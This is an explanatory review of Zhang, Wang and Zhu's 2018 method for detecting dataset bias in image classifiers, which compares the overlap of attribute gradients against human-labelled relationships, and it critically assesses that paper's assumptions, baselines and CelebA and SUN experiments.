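# Zhang Quanshi's 2018 method for finding dataset bias inside an image classifier

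## Why can a network with a good test score still have learned the wrong thing?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. Its makers usually judge it by a test score, the share of correct labels it gives to pictures they held back from training. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) proposed a way to check convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common kind of classifier, without test pictures. Their method finds which labels rely on the same units inside the trained network, compares the result with people's views on which labels belong together, and flags disagreements as possible signs of bias in the training pictures.

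Quanshi Zhang and Song-Chun Zhu worked at the University of California, Los Angeles. Wenguan Wang was affiliated with both that university and the Beijing Institute of Technology. The US Office of Naval Research, the explainable AI programme of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), and the National Science Foundation funded their work. Zhang later moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where, according to the John Hopcroft Center's page *Quanshi Zhang*, he leads a group on explainable AI.

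### What the labels leave open

A CNN processes an image in layers. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of numbers. The network slides every filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a horizontal dark edge. The sums for one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map, which shows where in the image that pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so later layers respond to larger, more complicated patterns, and the last layers combine everything into output scores. The filters start out random, and training adjusts them over many passes through the labelled pictures to bring the scores closer to the labels.

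The networks in the 2018 paper predict whether a picture has attributes such as "smiling", "black hair" or "wearing lipstick". They score each attribute separately, and a score above zero counts as "present". The paper's main training set, CelebA, has more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each labeled for forty attributes.

These labels apply to the whole picture, so a "smiling" label comes without a box around the mouth. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason why attribute networks are especially sensitive to bias in their data. Training favours any feature that accompanies the label often enough to yield correct scores. In their example, smiling and black hair both tend to appear on faces with certain eye or nose features. A network trained on such data may use eye and nose features to predict both attributes, although one concerns the mouth and the other the hair.

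In the paper's terms, a feature of this kind is a biased representation when it co-occurs with the attribute but has no meaningful connection to it. The second condition matters because using context is not always a mistake. Most people would accept heavy make-up, but not eye shape, as a clue that someone is wearing lipstick. The definition and the method built on it therefore depend on human judgement about which features are meaningfully connected to an attribute.

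### The lipstick example

The paper opens with a CNN trained to score faces for lipstick. Zhang and colleagues took two face pictures and altered the mouths by hand, masking the mouth region or pasting in another mouth. Either edit should have changed the lipstick score a lot, but the score barely changed. They then drew heat maps of the units the score depended on, with red for units that raised it and blue for units that lowered it, and found that the network relied on parts of the face unrelated to lipstick.

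Two chosen faces cannot show how often this happens, and a face with a masked mouth is unlike anything in the training set, so the exact response should be read with caution. The edit is still informative, because if a score does not change when the mouth does, most of it must come from somewhere else. Yet the network was good at recognizing lipstick by the usual standard, with an error rate of 8.1% for that attribute in the paper's CelebA experiment, compared with an average of 11.1%.

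### Why the test set does not help

Researchers commonly make a test set by setting aside part of the collection they train on, so the test pictures share the coincidences in the training pictures. As an invented example, suppose the task is to detect lipstick in a test set of 1,000 faces, and 960 of them have either both lipstick and eye make-up or neither. A network that uses only the eyes gets those 960 right and the other 40 wrong, so it scores 96%. A network that uses the mouth, but misreads one mouth in 25, also scores 96%.

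Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of grey indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. Without the squares, the same kind of network had scored 96% on the test images. The test score exposed the shortcut only because the experimenters had planted it and knew to randomise the shade in the test images. If they had randomly split the training images into training and test sets, the shade would have indicated the digit in both.

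*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Conventional testing can expose flaws that come from dataset bias if the tester knows which pictures to score separately, so Zhang and colleagues go a little too far when they say it "cannot" examine them. In the invented example, scoring the 40 unusual faces separately would reveal the problem at once, and Zhang and colleagues later check their own predictions this way. But it is hard to know which faces to separate. Forty attributes make 780 pairs, each with four combinations of present and absent, and some combinations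 have hardly any pictures. A feature like eye shape may not be labeled at all.

According to the paper, the amount of bias in the training data need not match the amount in the network, so searching the training labels for attributes that co-occur too often may not show how biased the network is. In the paper's experiments, a slight skew in the data did a lot of damage for some pairs of attributes and very little for others.

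### Two meanings of "dataset bias"

The 2018 paper cites Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) for the idea of bias in how people collect training pictures, though the 2011 paper is mainly about how datasets differ from each other. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to name which of twelve well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they trained a classifier to recognise cars on one dataset and tested it on others, its average precision (a standard accuracy measure) fell from 53.4% to 27.5%. They attributed this to how collectors chose pictures, how photographers framed them, how labellers named things, and what each dataset supplied as examples of "not a car".

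Dataset bias persisted as networks improved. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, found that features from a CNN separated the datasets more easily than older hand-designed features did. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, ran the same test on three huge web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network identified the source of a picture 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 45.4% for twenty human volunteers. Accuracy stayed fairly high when they blurred the pictures or added noise, so they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

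Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that reading. Typical picture size differs between the collections, and resizing a picture to fit the network leaves faint marks that depend on its original size. They fed three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. The collections do seem to differ in content too, since Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, replaced every picture with a one-sentence description and could still identify the dataset from the text 63.8% of the time. But the networks that Saleknia and Sabokrou tested had scored 84 to 87% on held-out pictures, and a good part of that evidently came from resizing marks, a misleading cue like the one in the lipstick example.

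The 2018 paper is about the second meaning, misleading co-occurrence within one collection. Liu and He similarly distinguish how well a dataset covers the world from the social bias, such as gender or racial bias, that a single dataset can contain. Their example is a set of indoor furniture photographs, which is mostly free of social bias but covers very little of the world. Zhang's subject is broader than social bias because it includes any accidental pairing of attributes, even in pictures of landscapes and buildings. The two meanings are connected in practice, because a network that relies on a coincidence in one dataset is likely to fail on another where the coincidence does not hold. But someone who knows that two datasets differ still can't tell from that which attribute the network is inferring from the wrong part of the face.

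### The tools already available

By 2017 researchers had several ways to look for this kind of problem. The best known was LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts. To explain an image's classification, LIME divides the image into patches, greys out random sets of them, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. Gradient heat maps serve a similar purpose, but use calculus to measure how much a slight change in each part of the image, or of an inner layer, would change the score, and colour the image accordingly.

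Heat maps had already revealed dataset bias. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced one popular type of heat map, describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses using 250 search-engine pictures of each. Its test accuracy was only 82%. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The experimenters then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set.

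Zhang and colleagues complain that such tools require a person to check the pictures one by one, whereas their own method goes through all the attributes in a batch. This is broadly fair, though Ribeiro and colleagues had also offered a procedure for choosing a small, varied set of explanations to represent the whole model. Ross and colleagues made much the same complaint about LIME. In their method, annotators mark the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them.

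Two other groups tested models without examining their internals. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measured how a feature can affect a model's output through a stand-in, as when a lender ignores race but uses zip codes in a segregated city. They altered the data so that the remaining features no longer predicted the suspect one, then measured how far the model's accuracy dropped. This method suits tables with named columns better than pixels. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, searched for errors that a model makes with high confidence. In their example, a model trained on pictures of only black dogs and only white or brown cats confidently labels a white dog a cat. Their algorithm groups new cases by similarity and selects a limited number for a person to label, concentrating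 on groups where errors have already appeared. It can find the error in this example only if the new cases include white dogs.

Zhang and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their method is the first to discover potentially biased representations in an already trained CNN without test samples. None of the tools above is clearly a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that theirs is the first study to diagnose unreliable context in a CNN's representations with respect to dataset bias. This claim is harder to accept, because heat maps in the doctor-and-nurse experiment had already shown a CNN relying on a gendered cue, and the experimenters had traced the cue to their training pictures.

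Zhang and Zhu (2018) drew a general argument from the lipstick result in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, a survey of methods for looking inside networks. They argued that high accuracy on test images does not ensure that a CNN has learned correct representations, so people usually cannot fully trust a network unless they can see which patterns its predictions rest on. The survey offers no new measurements to support this. It uses the same pair of faces as evidence and adds that the network was identifying lipstick by features of the eyes.

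The 2018 paper's discussion describes "how can we ensure the CNN learns what we expect it to learn" as a "commonly ignored" question in artificial intelligence. That seems unfair to Ribeiro, Lakkaraju, Ross and their co-authors, who had all worked on versions of the question in the previous two years. The paper's method can't ensure this either, since it checks a network only against relationships that somebody thought to write down.

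## How does the method compare what the network learned with what people expect?

The mined relationship between two attributes is how much they rely on the same units inside the network, and their ground-truth relationship is a person's opinion on whether they belong together. The method must express both as numbers to measure how far they conflict.

### Finding the units behind a score

Take one image, one attribute and one layer of the network, and write the values of all the units in that layer as a long list, x. The later layers turn x into the attribute's score, Y, mostly by multiplying and adding. The main exception is the ReLU, a step between layers that replaces negative numbers with zero. But for any one image it is settled which numbers become zero, and the rest of the calculation reduces to a weighted sum:

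Y = ν·x + b

The list ν (nu) holds one weight for each unit, and ν·x is the sum of each unit's value times its weight. Each weight is a gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that unit's value. Back-propagation, which training also uses to adjust the filters, computes all the weights in one pass from the score back to the chosen layer. The constant b is Y minus ν·x.

A different image activates different units, so it has its own ν and b. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network as a whole is highly non-linear and that the formula describes it only near one image, but they expect it to hold under most small changes to that image.

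A layer has a great many units, and most matter little for any one attribute. For each attribute, Zhang and colleagues therefore choose a mask, ρ (rho), with a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to ignore. Multiplying ν by the mask, unit by unit, gives a shorter set of weights, v, and the score is now approximately v·x + b. The best mask is the one that makes this total smallest:

(average over training images of (v·x + b − Y)²) + λ × (number of units kept)

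The squared term grows as the shortened sum moves away from the real score. λ (lambda) is a fixed penalty for each unit kept, so a unit stays only if removing it would add more than λ to the squared term. Because there are far too many possible masks to try, Zhang and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step. The units that remain are the attribute's inference patterns.

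This trade-off between accuracy and simplicity comes from LIME, which picks its image patches with Lasso, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum with mostly zero weights. But LIME must run the classifier on many altered copies of each image, and Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. Computing gradients takes only one backward pass, which matters with forty attributes and 200,000 images.

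LIME also picks new patches for every image, whereas Zhang's mask for an attribute is the same for all images. Zhang and colleagues expect the mask for a nose attribute to cover mainly the nose region. A fixed mask is reasonable for cropped faces, where noses are in roughly the same place, but less so for landscapes, where a tree can be anywhere.

The masking step also has a loophole, because ignored units can cancel each other out. Since b comes from the full sum, the error on an image is the square of the ignored units' combined contribution. If one ignored unit adds 3 to the score on every image and another subtracts 3, the error is zero, although the score depends on both.

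### Measuring the overlap between two attributes

Each attribute now has a list of weights for the image. The mined relationship between two attributes is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

c = (v₁·v₂) / (|v₁| × |v₂|)

Here |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the list v. The cosine is 1 if the two scores depend on the same units in the same proportions, −1 if the proportions are the same but each unit affects the two scores in opposite directions, and 0 if the scores have no units in common.

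An invented layer with four units, one each at the hair, eyes, nose and mouth, shows the calculation for black hair and smiling.

| | Hair | Eyes | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit values, x | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Black hair: all weights, ν | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Black hair: after the mask, v | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Smiling: all weights, ν | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Smiling: after the mask, v | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

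For black hair, ν·x is 7.1. If b is −5, the score is 2.1, so the network predicts black hair. Ignoring the mouth unit changes the score to 2.0, a squared error of 0.01. If λ is 0.05 and other images give similar errors, the mask drops that unit. Ignoring the hair unit would give a squared error of 1, so the mask keeps it. The two masked lists each have length 3, and their dot product is 2×2 + 2×2 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. If the network had used only the hair unit for black hair and only the mouth unit for smiling, the cosine would have been 0.

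The cosine leaves out the remainder, b. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that in a ReLU network b comes from the bias terms, the constants that units add to their sums. They argue that ignoring these terms does little harm in a simple linear model, but that the harm compounds quickly in a deep network, where every unit has one. So two attributes may have more or less in common than their cosine indicates.

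### Turning cosines into a measure of conflict

Zhang and colleagues compute the cosine on every training image that has at least one of the two attributes. They leave out images with neither because they found that the network learns to represent an attribute mainly from images that have it. These cosines form the distribution Q.

A person labels how each pair of attributes should be related. For faces, the five labels range from "definitely negative" to "definitely positive", with "not related" in between. "Definitely negative" is for attributes that exclude each other, such as black and blond hair. In Zhang and Zhu's example, lipstick is positively related to heavy make-up and unrelated to black hair.

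People have no natural sense of what cosine a "probably positive" pair should have, so Zhang and colleagues derive the expected values from the trained network. They take all the pairs with the same label and calculate the mean, μ, and variance, σ², of their cosines. The expected distribution for that label, P, is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with this mean and variance.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far Q departs from P:

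KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)] dc, for c from −1 to 1

P(c) and Q(c) are the densities of the two distributions at a cosine of c. The formula averages the logarithm of their ratio, giving more weight to cosines that are more common under P. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the mean cosine is 0 for unrelated pairs and 0.5 for black hair and smiling, the KL divergence is 0.5² / (2 × 0.2²), or about 3.1.

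Either attribute in a pair could be responsible for a high KL divergence. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues average the divergence over all the labelled pairs that include a given attribute. If smiling conflicts with five other attributes, and black hair only with smiling, then smiling is more likely to be responsible. They add that one wrong human label has little effect on the average, since it is one of many.

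### Blind spots and failure modes

A pair with a high KL divergence can be one of two things. In a blind spot, people expect a relationship, positive or negative, that the network has not encoded. In a failure mode, the network has encoded a relationship that conflicts with the label, so it is likely to err on images that break the relationship. The paper separates them with two rules, where m is the pair's average cosine over the images:

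- It is a blind spot if m is between −0.2 and 0.2, and differs from μ by more than 0.2.
- It is a failure mode if m is below −0.2 or above 0.2, and differs from μ by more than 0.2.

The network wrongly treats black hair and smiling as positively related (m = 0.5, μ = 0), so it risks misjudging images with one attribute and not the other. Of these two combinations, Zhang and colleagues choose the one that is rarer in the training set as the failure mode, presumably because the network had fewer chances to learn from it. If there were 900 unsmiling faces with black hair and 2,600 smiling faces without it, the failure mode would be the unsmiling faces with black hair. The network would tend to score them too high for smiling or too low for black hair. When the network wrongly treats two attributes as negatively related, the researchers choose between images with both attributes and images with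 neither.

Heavy make-up and lipstick could form a blind spot in the same four-unit layer. If the masked weights are (0, 4, 3, 0) for make-up and (0, 0, 1, 5) for lipstick, their dot product is 3 and their lengths are 5 and 5.1, so the cosine is 0.12. If the average over all images is also 0.12, and positively related pairs have a mean of 0.5, the gap is 0.38 and the pair is a blind spot.

But this invented network is not obviously flawed. It uses the eyes and nose to detect make-up, and the mouth to detect lipstick. Two attributes can occur together in the world without a network having to detect them from the same part of the image, so a blind spot is weaker evidence of a flaw than a failure mode is.

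The rules also don't quite match the definitions. A positively related pair with μ = 0.3 and m = 0.6 counts as a failure mode, although the relationship is positive in both the network and the labeller's annotations. If positively related pairs had a mean of only 0.15, a pair with no overlap would not count as a blind spot. The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.2 and no cutoff for a "high" KL divergence, and its experiments simply rank the pairs.

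### Why the first layer?

The method could use any convolutional layer. Zhang and colleagues use the first of the five in AlexNet, a CNN. According to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), AlexNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Each unit in that layer therefore responds to a patch about a twentieth of the image's width. Units in later layers cover larger areas, so it is harder to tell which part of the face they respond to.

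A drawback is that first-layer units detect only simple features. *Network Dissection* (2017), which matched units in AlexNet and other networks to concepts that people recognise, found that colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. Zhang and colleagues argue that location is enough to tell attributes apart, because the edges that indicate black hair should be in different places from those that indicate smiling.

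That works for hair and mouths. It is less convincing for smiling and lipstick, because the network could properly use the edge of the lips to judge both. The weights reflect all the later layers, and if an edge raises one score and lowers the other, the cosine falls. But the cosine can't distinguish a shared shortcut from legitimate shared evidence. Also, an attribute like "young" or "attractive" has no single proper location.

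### What "without testing samples" means

Zhang and colleagues call their method a "zero-shot diagnosis", meaning that it needs no test images. It still needs the training images to compute the gradients and fit the masks, and it needs their attribute labels to select the images for Q and find the rarer combination. Someone who has downloaded a network without its training data can't run the method as described.

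The method also needs people to label pairs of attributes. With n attributes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 780 for forty attributes, 3,160 for eighty and 499,500 for a thousand. The labeller may skip any pair, but the work still grows roughly with the square of the number of attributes. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a new CNN usually takes thousands or millions of labelled samples. Labelling the pairs is little work for forty attributes, though it would not be for a thousand. The 780 pairs need fewer judgements than labelling forty attributes on twenty test images, which would take 800.

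### When the network sets its own standard

The comparison is partly circular because the Gaussian is fitted to the network's own cosines. If a network inferred most facial attributes from the same few signs of a person's sex, attributes that people call unrelated might typically have a cosine of 0.4, which would become the mean for "not related". The biased pairs would then look normal. A pair that the network had learned properly, with a cosine of 0, would be 0.4 from the mean, and the rules would count it as a blind spot.

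Zhang and colleagues assume that most pairs are well learned, so that biased ones stand out as outliers. The assumption is plausible for a network with a few isolated flaws, but it excludes the worst case, a bias that affects most of the attributes. The fitted means are a partial check, because a mean well above zero for "not related" would be a sign of such a bias. They report that the means were in the expected order, from "definitely positive" down to "definitely negative", but they do not give the values. Without the values, readers can't tell whether a common bias raised all five means, because the order would be the same.

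They also say that users can define other distributions to suit their task. A user could set the mean for "not related" to zero by hand, and that mean would then no longer depend on the network. The right number for "probably positive" is much less clear.

### When a narrow distribution looks like bias

KL divergence depends on the width of Q as well as its centre. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) explains that KL(P‖Q) is large when P has substantial probability where Q has almost none. A pair whose cosines vary little can therefore score badly even if they are centred in the right place.

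Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this, but a calculation with invented numbers, separate from their paper, shows how large the effect can be. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive the KL divergence between two Gaussians, which for a single variable is:

KL(P‖Q) = ½ [σ_P²/σ_Q² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²/σ_Q² − 1 + ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²)]

The KL divergence can be higher for a harmless pair than for one that conflicts with its label. If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, a pair with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 has the expected mean and just varies less than usual, but its KL divergence is ½ (16 − 1 − 2.77), or 6.1. A pair with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2 does conflict with its label, but its KL divergence is 0.4² / (2 × 0.2²), or 2.0, about a third as high. With P and Q swapped in the formula, the harmless pair would score 0.9 and the conflicting one still 2.0.

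This can happen in practice because P will tend to be wide. If P's variance comes from pooling the cosines of many pairs, as the paper's wording suggests, it includes both the variation within each pair and the differences between pairs, so an ordinary pair's distribution will usually be narrower than P. The 0.2 rules give some protection, since the harmless pair has no gap between m and μ and so counts as neither a blind spot nor a failure mode. The average for each attribute has no such filter, so an attribute can rank as badly learned partly because the network treats it consistently.

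### Shortcuts that no other attribute uses

Even a perfect measure of conflict would miss some biases, because the method measures only overlap between attributes. If the network recognised smiling by the shape of the ears, and no other attribute depended on the ears, smiling would have a cosine near zero with every other attribute, and its unrelated pairs would show no conflict. Similarly, the network's use of eye features for lipstick shows up only if some other labelled attribute relies on the same features.

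### Attributes with an indirect connection

Zhang and colleagues point out that the human labels don't fit some pairs of attributes well. For example, a network may use rosy cheeks to recognise lipstick. The two are only indirectly related, since both can be signs of make-up, so neither "positively related" nor "not related" seems right. Similarly, wearing a necktie is directly related to being male, and only through that to having a moustache.

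In Zhang's method, the label for a pair of attributes should depend on what the user wants to check. Labelling necktie and moustache as unrelated tests whether the network uses moustaches as a clue to neckties. Labelling them as positively related accepts that clue as legitimate. If neither label seems trustworthy, the user can leave the pair out.

This is sensible, but it means that two careful people can reach opposite verdicts on the same network without either making a mistake. Leaving out doubtful pairs may also exclude some of those that most need checking. Attributes with an indirect connection are hard to label, but they tend to appear together in photographs, which makes a network likely to use one as a shortcut to the other.

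## What did the experiments show, and how far can they be trusted?

Zhang and colleagues first ranked attributes by how badly a network had learned them. They then planted biases in the training data to see whether the method would find them, and finally predicted which images a network would get wrong.

### Networks, pictures and labels

All the networks were AlexNets. The pictures came from CelebA, cropped to the face, and from the SUN Attribute database, which has 14,000 photographs of scenes with labels for 102 attributes, such as "trees", "glossy" and "man-made". Most of these attributes appear in very few photographs, so the researchers kept the 24 that were most evenly split between present and absent.

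For CelebA, the researchers labelled 597 of the 780 possible pairs: 549 as not related, 21 as probably negative, 18 as probably positive and 9 as definitely negative. None were counted as "definitely positive", yet the paper ranks the mean cosine for that label above the others, so one of the two statements must contain an error. For SUN, they labelled 83 pairs as positive and 63 as negative, with no "not related" option. The SUN results therefore do not cover the paper's central case, in which a network links two unrelated attributes.

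The first and third experiments used one network per dataset, with no repeat runs to show how much the results depend on the random starting filters. The paper includes no link to code and no value for λ, the penalty for each unit kept. Its diagram shows only a random 300 of the labelled relationships, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose some of the labels as well as some of the settings themselves.

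### Experiment 1: low error, high divergence

The paper ranks 39 CelebA attributes, all except "blurry", by average KL divergence. "Attractive" was the worst learned, followed by lipstick, heavy make-up and double chin. The paper uses smiling to illustrate how a network might rely on the wrong part of the face, but smiling came 30th, so the network had learned it comparatively well.

The network's error rates for lipstick (8.1%) and double chin (4.5%) were both below average. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that a network can have a low error rate on an attribute and still represent it poorly.

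The double-chin attribute is poor evidence for this, because few faces in CelebA have one. According to *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017), there are about twenty faces without a double chin for each face with one. A program that always answered "no" would be wrong on about 4.8% of images, so the network's 4.5% error rate is only slightly better. For this reason, *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) replaces plain accuracy on CelebA with the average of two accuracies, one on images with the attribute and one on images without it.

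Lipstick is the better example. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) reports that lipstick appears in 47% of CelebA's images, so always answering "no" would be wrong almost half the time. The network's error rate was 8.1%, so it had learned something useful about who wears lipstick, though not necessarily from the mouth.

But the two measures could also disagree because KL divergence is a poor guide to how well a network has learned an attribute, and the ranking would then look the same. The 2018 paper supports the ranking with heat maps that show the network relying on the wrong parts of the image, but these are selected examples.

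Zhang, Bieri and Günther provide some independent support. They drew heat maps for a newer network, ResNet-50, trained on all forty attributes. For very unbalanced attributes, the network often based the common answer on the corners of the image or on a built-in constant, as a default. Some of this reliance on corners spread to balanced attributes, including "attractive" and lipstick, the top two in the 2018 ranking. It disappeared when they gave the rarer answers more weight in training. So a network can rely on the wrong part of the image for lipstick because *other* attributes are rare, even if no misleading feature occurs with lipstick in the data.

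### Experiment 2: planting the bias

In the second experiment, the researchers had the advantage of knowing where the bias was. They randomly chose ten pairs of attributes from each dataset. For each pair, they removed a share of the training images that had exactly one of the two attributes, which made the attributes appear together more consistently. They then trained a new network and measured the pair's KL divergence.

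They removed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of these images for CelebA, and 50%, 75% or all of them for SUN. This took 40 CelebA networks and 30 SUN networks. The divergence was large when they removed all the images and usually smaller when they removed fewer.

The most extreme level of bias is an easy test because every image has both attributes or neither, so the two sets of labels are identical and the network can't learn from the training data that the attributes are different. The decline at lower levels is more informative and is the paper's best evidence that the measure responds to dataset bias. But the networks trained on more biased data also had fewer training images, and the paper describes no control in which the researchers removed the same number of images at random. The paper's summary mentions "high correlations" between divergence and dataset bias, but the paper gives curves and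 no correlation coefficient.

A small bias between heavy make-up and pointy nose had a huge effect on the network, while a small bias between male and oval face had little effect. This is the paper's evidence that the bias in a network can differ from the bias in its data.

Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured the bias in the data. Suppose that, of 10,000 faces, 1,000 have both attributes, 3,000 have only the first, 1,000 have only the second and 5,000 have neither. These invented counts give a correlation of 0.10 between the two labels. Removing a quarter of the faces with exactly one attribute raises it to 0.22, half to 0.37, three quarters to 0.59, and all of them to 1. Each further quarter removed raises the correlation by a different amount, and the amounts depend on the starting counts. A network that responded in exact proportion to the correlation would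 therefore still seem to respond unevenly, and differently for each pair of attributes.

They say the pair was robust because the network could easily find the correct patterns for male and oval face. This is doubtful for oval face, because people disagree about which faces are oval. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA faces. They disagreed on 466 faces for "oval face" and 490 for "pointy nose", close to the 500 expected from coin tosses. In Zhang, Bieri and Günther's unbalanced network, the rarer answer for each of these attributes was wrong more than half the time.

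### Experiment 3: blind spots

The method found five blind spots in the CelebA network. The network had not encoded the expected positive relationships between "attractive" and each of earrings, neckties and necklaces. Nor had it encoded the expected negative relationships between "chubby" and "oval face", and between having bangs and wearing a hat.

The top SUN blind spots were missing negative relationships between foliage and man-made (a KL divergence of 1.050), leaves and man-made (1.048), and trees and "mostly vertical components" (1.020). A missing positive relationship between cloth and matte came next (0.982). Five of the top ten involve foliage, leaves or trees, so the list contains fewer than ten separate findings.

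Some of the expectations are also odd. Trees are vertical, so it is unclear why a network should treat them as evidence against vertical components. Zhang and colleagues say the network failed to separate man-made things from vegetation because the two appear together in many training images, which they call a typical dataset bias. But real streets and gardens contain both, so the network may have learned something true about scenes that the labeller's rule left out.

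### Experiment 3: failure modes

The failure modes can be tested more directly, because each one predicts errors on a particular combination of attributes. Suppose the network is predicted to err on unsmiling faces with black hair. The researchers measured its accuracy at judging smiles on all unsmiling test faces and at judging black hair on all black-haired test faces, then averaged the two. They repeated both measurements on only the faces that were both unsmiling and black-haired. The drop in accuracy is the difference between the two averages. The design is sensible because a network that is bad at unsmiling faces in general would do badly on both sides of the comparison.

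Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that uses only the training labels, without examining the network. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on ordinary images and on the predicted failure modes.

| Predicted failure modes | Zhang's method | Drop | Entropy baseline | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 73.81 → 40.22 | 33.59 | 74.10 → 60.37 | 13.73 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 67.06 → 49.23 | 17.83 | 68.24 → 59.79 | 8.45 |
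| SUN, top 50 | 65.73 → 38.86 | 26.87 | 59.29 → 35.62 | 23.67 |

The CelebA result is strong, because the network was right less than half the time on the five combinations that the method ranked highest. Higher-ranked combinations also tended to show larger drops, though not consistently. The paper's averages for the top 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 imply average drops of about 33.6, 18.1, 8.6, 21.2 and 7.7 points for the successive groups of five.

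The SUN result is much weaker. The method's advantage is 3.2 points for the top 50 and 2.2 for the top 40, with no error bars or results for shorter lists. The network was less accurate on the baseline's combinations (35.62%) than on the method's (38.86%). The baseline's drop is smaller only because it chose attributes on which the network was already less accurate.

The length of the SUN list is hard to reconcile with the method's assumption that most pairs are well learned. If the researchers followed their own rules, they flagged 60 of the 146 pairs (41%), 50 as failure modes and 10 as blind spots.

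### Did the baseline look in the wrong place?

For each pair of attributes, the baseline predicts failure on the rarest combination of present and absent. It then ranks the pairs by entropy, a measure of how evenly the training images are spread over the combinations:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of images with each combination, and the sum leaves out images with neither attribute. According to the paper, the baseline selects the pairs with the highest entropies. But entropy is highest when the combinations are equally common, as two invented pairs show.

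| | Both attributes | Only the first | Only the second | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.58 bits |
| Pair B | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 1.07 bits |

A network trained on pair B is trained on very few images with only the second attribute, so one would expect errors on those images. Pair A has no rare combination among the three, yet the baseline, as described, would choose it. If the description is accurate, the baseline searched where failures are least likely, so beating it is little evidence that the method works well.

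This may be a wording error, and the researchers may have selected the *lowest* entropies. The SUN results are weak evidence for this, since a drop of more than 23 points would be surprising on combinations that were common in the training data, but there is no way to tell without the code.

The comparison is also uneven because Zhang and colleagues' method uses hundreds of human judgements about which attributes belong together, while the baseline uses none. Correcting the entropy ranking would not fix this. A fairer baseline would use the same judgements to find attribute pairs that people call unrelated but that are strongly correlated in the training labels. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the method's advantage on CelebA comes from looking inside the network and how much from the human judgements.

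The researchers give a reason why counting labels should not be enough. Suppose 80% of faces with lipstick also have earrings, but only half of faces without lipstick do. If the network learns lipstick mainly from faces that have it, it may start to use earrings as a clue. If it learns mainly from faces without lipstick, nothing in those faces would lead it to do so. The label counts are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to predict which will happen. But the researchers also report that their networks learn mainly from images that have the attribute. If that is generally true, the 80% figure is the one that matters, and anyone can compute it from the labels.

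### How separate scoring became a standard test

The third experiment exposed the network's errors by scoring it separately on test images with different combinations of attributes, a method that later became common. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA and measured its accuracy separately on blond women, blond men, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network was 94.8% accurate overall but only 41.1% on its worst group.

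Overall test accuracy could hardly have shown this. *ExMap* (2024) counts 180 blond men among CelebA's 19,962 test images, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point. Training accuracy didn't show it either, because Sagawa and colleagues' network was at least 99.9% accurate on every group of training images. The network had fitted the rare faces without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

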